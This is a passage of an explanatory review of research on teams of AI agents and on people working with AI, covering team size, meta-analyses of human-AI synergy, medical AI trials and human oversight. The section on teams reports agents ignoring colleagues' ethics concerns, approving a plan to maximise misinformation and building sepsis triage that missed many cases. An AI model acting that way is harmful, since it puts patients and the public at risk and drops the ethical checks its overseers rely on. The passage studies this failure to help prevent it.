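Agents exchange more messages as their team grows. Kim and colleagues estimate that a task which takes one agent about 7 turns would take ten agents about 157. If the budget is fixed, this leaves each agent little for its own reasoning. In a test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

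Large teams may also do worse for reasons other than cost. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes a simple game in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag. The agents exchange guesses in pairs and try to name the country. Teams of GPT-4o agents became more accurate as they grew to 16 agents, then less accurate as they grew further.

Small teams often agreed on the wrong country, while large teams more often split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one game with the French flag, a team of 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, a team of 16 agreed on France, and a team of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag has similar red and white stripes.

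Part of the explanation is how likely a team is to contain each kind of evidence. Suppose 20% of the pieces clearly point to the right country and 3% clearly point to a rival. The chance that at least one agent in a team sees each kind is:

| Agents | Someone sees clear evidence for the truth | Someone sees clear evidence for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 39% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 86% |

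A team of 16 will probably include an agent that knows the right answer but none that is convinced of the wrong one, while a team of 64 will probably include both kinds. If neither side gives way, the undecided agents keep hearing both answers. This explains the lasting splits but not the fall in accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, agents that copied others without favouring either answer would become more accurate on average as the team grew. The model reproduces the fall only if undecided agents also find one answer easier to accept and the balance of evidence varies between games.

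Accuracy in this game is the average share of agents that end up with the right country. If France is the right answer, a team that always splits 60 to 40 in its favour scores 0.6, although a majority vote would be right every time. The decline in accuracy beyond 16 agents therefore doesn't show that the majority became less reliable. Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a false answer, because agreement leaves no one to correct the error. They also warn against applying results from the game directly to working teams of agents.

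Other changes affected accuracy more than team size did. When every agent could see all the others' guesses, better instructions for weighing those guesses raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. Among teams of eight, those that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did best. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different kinds of mistakes, so one could sometimes correct the other.

### Good conduct does not always carry over

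Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and consider people's safety, and they mostly test this on one model at a time. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still behave this way in a team. The researchers, from Anthropic and the AI safety organisations Constellation Institute and MATS, set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones.

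In ten tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued by making discriminatory loans. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. In the other two tasks, the agents worked as a software team and built a system to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

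With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics in all three settings. Single agents earned high ethics scores when they refused tasks, which they did more often than teams, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

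The higher business scores are weaker evidence that the teams were more capable. In the sepsis task, treating fewer patients saves money but misses more cases, so the same decision can raise the business score and lower the ethics score.

Transcripts suggest that dividing the work contributed. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered its ethics, while a team member that only had to search the web or project revenue usually did not consider the ethics. Some agents raised concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had designed a more balanced system itself.

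A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, removed most of the difference in two settings and none of it in the third:

| Teams' ethics score minus single agents' (scale of 0 to 1) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. The risk of losing good conduct in a team therefore depends on the model and the task.

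Better models have not reliably removed the risk. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the software tasks with newer models and a team of one manager and eight programmers. The sepsis system had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach the first target would alone raise the average to $1,445. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of all the models, so a team's good conduct on one task does not reliably predict its conduct on another.

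The researchers attribute much of the loss to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as outside their job. Sagan's extra guards may try less hard for a similar reason.

A group chat and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the system. With both measures, the teams' results returned to the range of single agents' results. Naming an expert did much less for Pappu and colleagues' teams on the survival tasks, where the expert still had only one vote. The tasks are too different to compare directly,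 but the programmer in charge of safety, unlike the expert, could change the result without persuading anyone.

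## Does a person working with an AI do better than either alone?

A person and an AI system form a team whose members may differ greatly in ability and make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers judge such teams by two standards. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy, or complementarity, means the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 80%. This team achieves augmentation but not synergy, because the AI is more accurate alone.

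### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

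The measure g, known as Hedges' g, is

(average score of one group − average score of the other)/standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Dividing by the standard deviation allows researchers to combine experiments that use different scales. If people working alone average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 65. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI then does better than about 70% of people without it. On the same scale, a g of −0.35 is a loss of 3.5 points compared with the better partner.

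Excluding the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The loss may also be slightly overstated, because the better partner's score, like any top score, is partly luck. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the averages are poor predictors of the result in any particular job.

People gained more from AI when the AI alone was stronger than they were. Teams also did better, by both standards, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This resembles the finding that teams of AI agents gain most from work that divides easily. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. Researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are suited to being divided, so only an experiment could show that dividing the work causes the improvement.

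AI agents did nearly all of the review. OpenAI models found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and an Anthropic model checked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched theirs for 90% of the papers judged on their abstracts and 83% of those judged on their full text, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks also covered 30 papers per stage. Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but it is still consistent with errors in almost one paper in ten. The two companies' models could also make the same mistakes. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it is weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

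### Which partner is stronger

The new result closely matches an earlier one by the same researchers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

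On average, teams beat both partners when the person was stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse than their stronger partner alone when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than that partner when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but only 34 results covered such tasks, too few to rule out chance.

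One set of experiments kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed the task:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, and the figures fit this explanation. If the partners' errors were independent, exactly one partner would be right on 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. To reach the scores in the table, people would have had to choose the right answer for about 60% of those reviews and 86% of those birds. They would have done better on those reviews by always following the AI, which would have been right 69% of the time. On those birds, always following their own judgment would have been right only 61% of the time, so they used the AI's advice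 well.

### How overriding a good adviser lowers accuracy

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The result then depends on how many of the AI's errors the person corrects and how many of its right answers the person rejects.

A person who can correct some of an AI's errors makes the team more accurate than the AI alone only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person knows enough to correct 40 of its 100 errors. If the person overrides the AI in only those 40 cases, the team is right on 940 cases, or 94%. If the person corrects 30 errors but also replaces 60 right answers with wrong ones, the team is right on 900 + 30 − 60 = 870 cases, or 87%, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

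More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r,

and it exceeds the AI's only if r/w is greater than a/(1 − a). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person must correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right answers. In the example, r is 30% and w is 6.7%, a ratio of only 4.5.

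The next table keeps this person the same and changes the AI.

| AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 47 | 74.3% |
| 80% | 60 | 53 | 80.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 60 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 15 | 63 | 90.2% |

The person improves on the AI's accuracy until it reaches about 82%. Above that, the AI makes so few errors that the person spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones. Real people would probably change their behaviour as the AI improved. They might override it less, which would reduce the harm, but the remaining errors might also be harder to spot. If the pattern holds, teams in which a person has the last word will find it harder to do better than either member alone as AI improves.

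### Different errors

A person can correct an AI only if the two sometimes make mistakes on different questions. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens with 145 people and five image-recognition systems. The people and the systems classified distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined each pair's answers and confidence, so nobody had to decide whether to take advice.

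The model estimates a hidden correlation, ρ, which measures how far two partners' impressions of the same image lean the same way. It was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. If the person's sensitivity is h and the machine's is m, the sensitivity of the pair is

√[(h² + m² − 2ρhm)/(1 − ρ²)].

When two partners are equally sensitive, their combined sensitivity is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of either alone, where ρ is their correlation. A person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 are about 20% more sensitive together, while two machines with a correlation of 0.7 are only 8% more sensitive.

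With these correlations, adding a person with 80% of a machine's sensitivity helps slightly more than adding a second machine of equal quality, while adding a person with 70% helps less. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Beating each partner alone is a different standard. By their formula, a pair never does worse than its better partner if the two judgments are weighted correctly, so the losses in the meta-analyses probably come from how people weigh the AI's advice.

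Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim to prove in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a pair can beat its better member only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below an exact threshold. Above it, they argue, no rule that combines the partners' answers and confidence can help. For equally accurate partners, they put the threshold at roughly the partners' own accuracy, so two partners who are each right 80% of the time would need an error correlation below about 0.8.

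Their formula doesn't support that figure. For two partners with accuracy a, the threshold is a²/(1 − a). This is 0.5 when both are guessing on yes-or-no questions, as they say, but 3.2 when both are right 80% of the time. Correlations can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 would rule nothing out. Guo and colleagues state that the formula is exact only for partners who do little better than chance, yet they apply the rule to radiologists who are right 75% of the time.

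The claim that some pairs cannot gain at all also conflicts with Steyvers and colleagues' formula, in which equally accurate partners gain at any correlation below 1. But the gain can be tiny. On yes-or-no questions, two partners who are each right 75% of the time and have a hidden correlation of 0.95 would be right 75.3% of the time together.

It is still good advice to find partners who make different errors. Guo and colleagues examined 4,000 human-AI pairs and found that pairs below their threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. Their results, like those of Steyvers and colleagues, concern combining answers that the partners have already given. A conversation in which one partner helps the other find a new answer could do better.

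### Confidence that tracks correctness

A person also needs a way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The AI's confidence can help if it is higher when the AI is right. On the most distorted images in Steyvers and colleagues' study, using both partners' confidence raised the accuracy of human-AI pairs from 67% to 75%.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this with people who made the final decision themselves. They showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Each person answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AI assistants, and could then change their own answer. Li and Steyvers measured how informative an assistant's confidence was by the probability that it was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means that the confidence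 doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Assistant's accuracy | How informative its confidence was | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did much better when the assistant's confidence was informative, even though its answers were no more accurate. An assistant with 55% accuracy whose confidence indicated when it was right was more useful than one with 66% accuracy and less informative confidence. With the two best assistants, people still scored a little below what was possible. If the person's and the assistant's errors were independent, someone who followed the assistant whenever it was right, and only then, would have scored 84% with the fourth assistant and 81% with the fifth.

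An assistant can be calibrated, meaning it is right as often as it claims to be, without helping a person decide which of its answers to reject. For example, an assistant that is right 66% of the time and always says it is 66% sure is perfectly calibrated, but it expresses the same confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Li and Steyvers revealed the correct answer after every round, which gave people a chance to learn what the assistant's confidence meant. Most experiments on people and AI don't provide this feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 described experiments that did. When the AI explained its advice but people received no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When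 people received both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do better than either partner alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the meta-analysis underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. The evidence is only suggestive, because none of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback also doesn't always work, as it did not remove the equality bias that Mahmoodi and colleagues found.

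### Doctors who receive AI advice

In medicine, people have given AI advice both too little weight and too much. In 2023 Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI predictions help radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its predictions as independent of their own.

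A radiologist and an AI that study the same image share much of their evidence, like two doctors who read the same test result. A radiologist who ignores this counts the shared evidence twice and will be too sure when the AI agrees. Giving the AI too little weight is a separate mistake, and a radiologist who makes it will keep too many wrong diagnoses when the AI disagrees. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct the double counting.

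Margondai and colleagues also describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms (breast X-rays) fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. In another trial, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from access to a much better diagnostician. Pappu and colleagues' teams of AI agents similarly failed to use an expert they could identify.

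### Combining diagnoses without asking anyone to defer

A program can combine the judgments of doctors and AI models without asking any doctor to change their diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written descriptions of patients and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors. Five language models also each listed their five most likely diagnoses for every patient.

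The program converted different names for the same disease into one standard term. It gave each diagnosis 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second place, 1/3 for a third place and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight based on past accuracy. Each model had its own weight, and all doctors shared one.

Suppose three equally weighted members each rank a different disease first, but two of them rank the third member's first choice second. That disease gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points and the other two get 1 point each, so the group chooses it even though only one member thought it most likely. The method works well if members who are wrong tend to choose different wrong diagnoses, because points for the right one then add up faster.

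Groups that combined doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, but adding one doctor to any of the five still gave better results than the model alone. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were.

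The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind the models of late 2026. A stronger model would leave fewer errors for doctors to correct, so the doctors would probably contribute less now. The doctors worked from written cases, which editors had chosen partly for their teaching value, and could not question or examine patients. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

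### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening, called MASAI, took place in Sweden's national breast screening programme. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two procedures, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the other, an AI system flagged high-risk images for extra scrutiny, and a single radiologist read the low-risk ones.

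The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the full results, published in 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear result | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.4% |

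Cancers that appear after a clear result are the most direct sign that screening missed something. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, a difference of only 11 cases. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size, so the trial is good evidence that AI did not make screening much worse, but only weak evidence that it reduced missed cancers.

The increase in cancers found at screening, from 262 to 338, is unlikely to be due to chance. Since only 11 fewer cancers appeared later, most of the extra 76 would probably not have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help settle this.

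An earlier report from the trial found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the procedure saved them time without a noticeable loss of quality. The AI's output determined how much attention each image received, and radiologists decided what the image showed. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial is evidence of augmentation but cannot show synergy. One researcher said the results do not support replacing health professionals, but the trial did not test that option.

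### Is beating both partners the right standard?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams usually expect a team to beat both partners, since otherwise they could use the better one alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly questions why people should be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons, if they improve only by following a more accurate AI.

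In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to treating complementarity as the gold standard. Like Goldman, they are reliabilists, who judge a belief by the process that produced it. A patient diagnosed by a doctor working with an AI needs to know whether the whole process is reliable. A record of the team outperforming each partner alone is evidence of this, but so are proper testing, clear limits on use, trained staff and regular monitoring.

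A team can be reliable without complementarity, which means doing better together than either partner does alone. If the AI never errs, for example, no team can do better than the AI. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve complementarity if they are right 40% of the time together, but nobody should rely on them. A team can also beat both partners on average while doing worse for one group of patients. Researchers can measure complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to accept the AI's advice about a current patient.

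Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to count costs. If Δ is the reduction in errors compared with the better partner and c is the cost of working together, the net gain is

Δ − λc,

where λ is the smallest reduction in errors that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a hospital will spend up to 100 minutes of a specialist's time to prevent one error. If working with an AI adds two minutes to each case and prevents 10 errors in 1,000 cases, each error prevented costs 200 minutes. The team beats both partners, but the hospital would do better to spend the time elsewhere.

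For these reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity. They are right that it is a poor target, since an institution could meet it by pairing two weak partners. But their alternative combines many kinds of evidence without specifying how much each should count, so it is harder to apply. Comparing the team with each partner is still the clearest way to find out what the person adds to accuracy. In the earlier example, a patient might reasonably accept a diagnosis from a team that is right 87% of the time, but the hospital should know that the AI alone would be right 90% of the time, and that keeping the person means 30 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000.

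### What a person adds besides accuracy

An institution may accept some loss of accuracy because of other things a person contributes. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists accountability, ethical judgment and an understanding of context among people's strengths, and notes that an AI cannot bear responsibility. A doctor can answer to a patient for a decision, and a court can hold the doctor to account.

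People also decide what counts as success. An AI might predict accurately how long a patient will live with each treatment, but the patient has to decide how much discomfort an extra year is worth. Most experiments leave out this contribution because the researchers have already fixed the goal and the right answers.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish this choice of goals from the skill of checking an AI's work. Checking takes practice, and people may lose the skill if they rely on AI. In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found a type of growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed, so it is uncertain whether the doctors had become less skilled.

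Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions doesn't ensure useful oversight. Green (2022) surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Such policies can give false reassurance about a flawed system. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output and measuring how many the reviewer catches. An institution would also need to count the correct answers the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.
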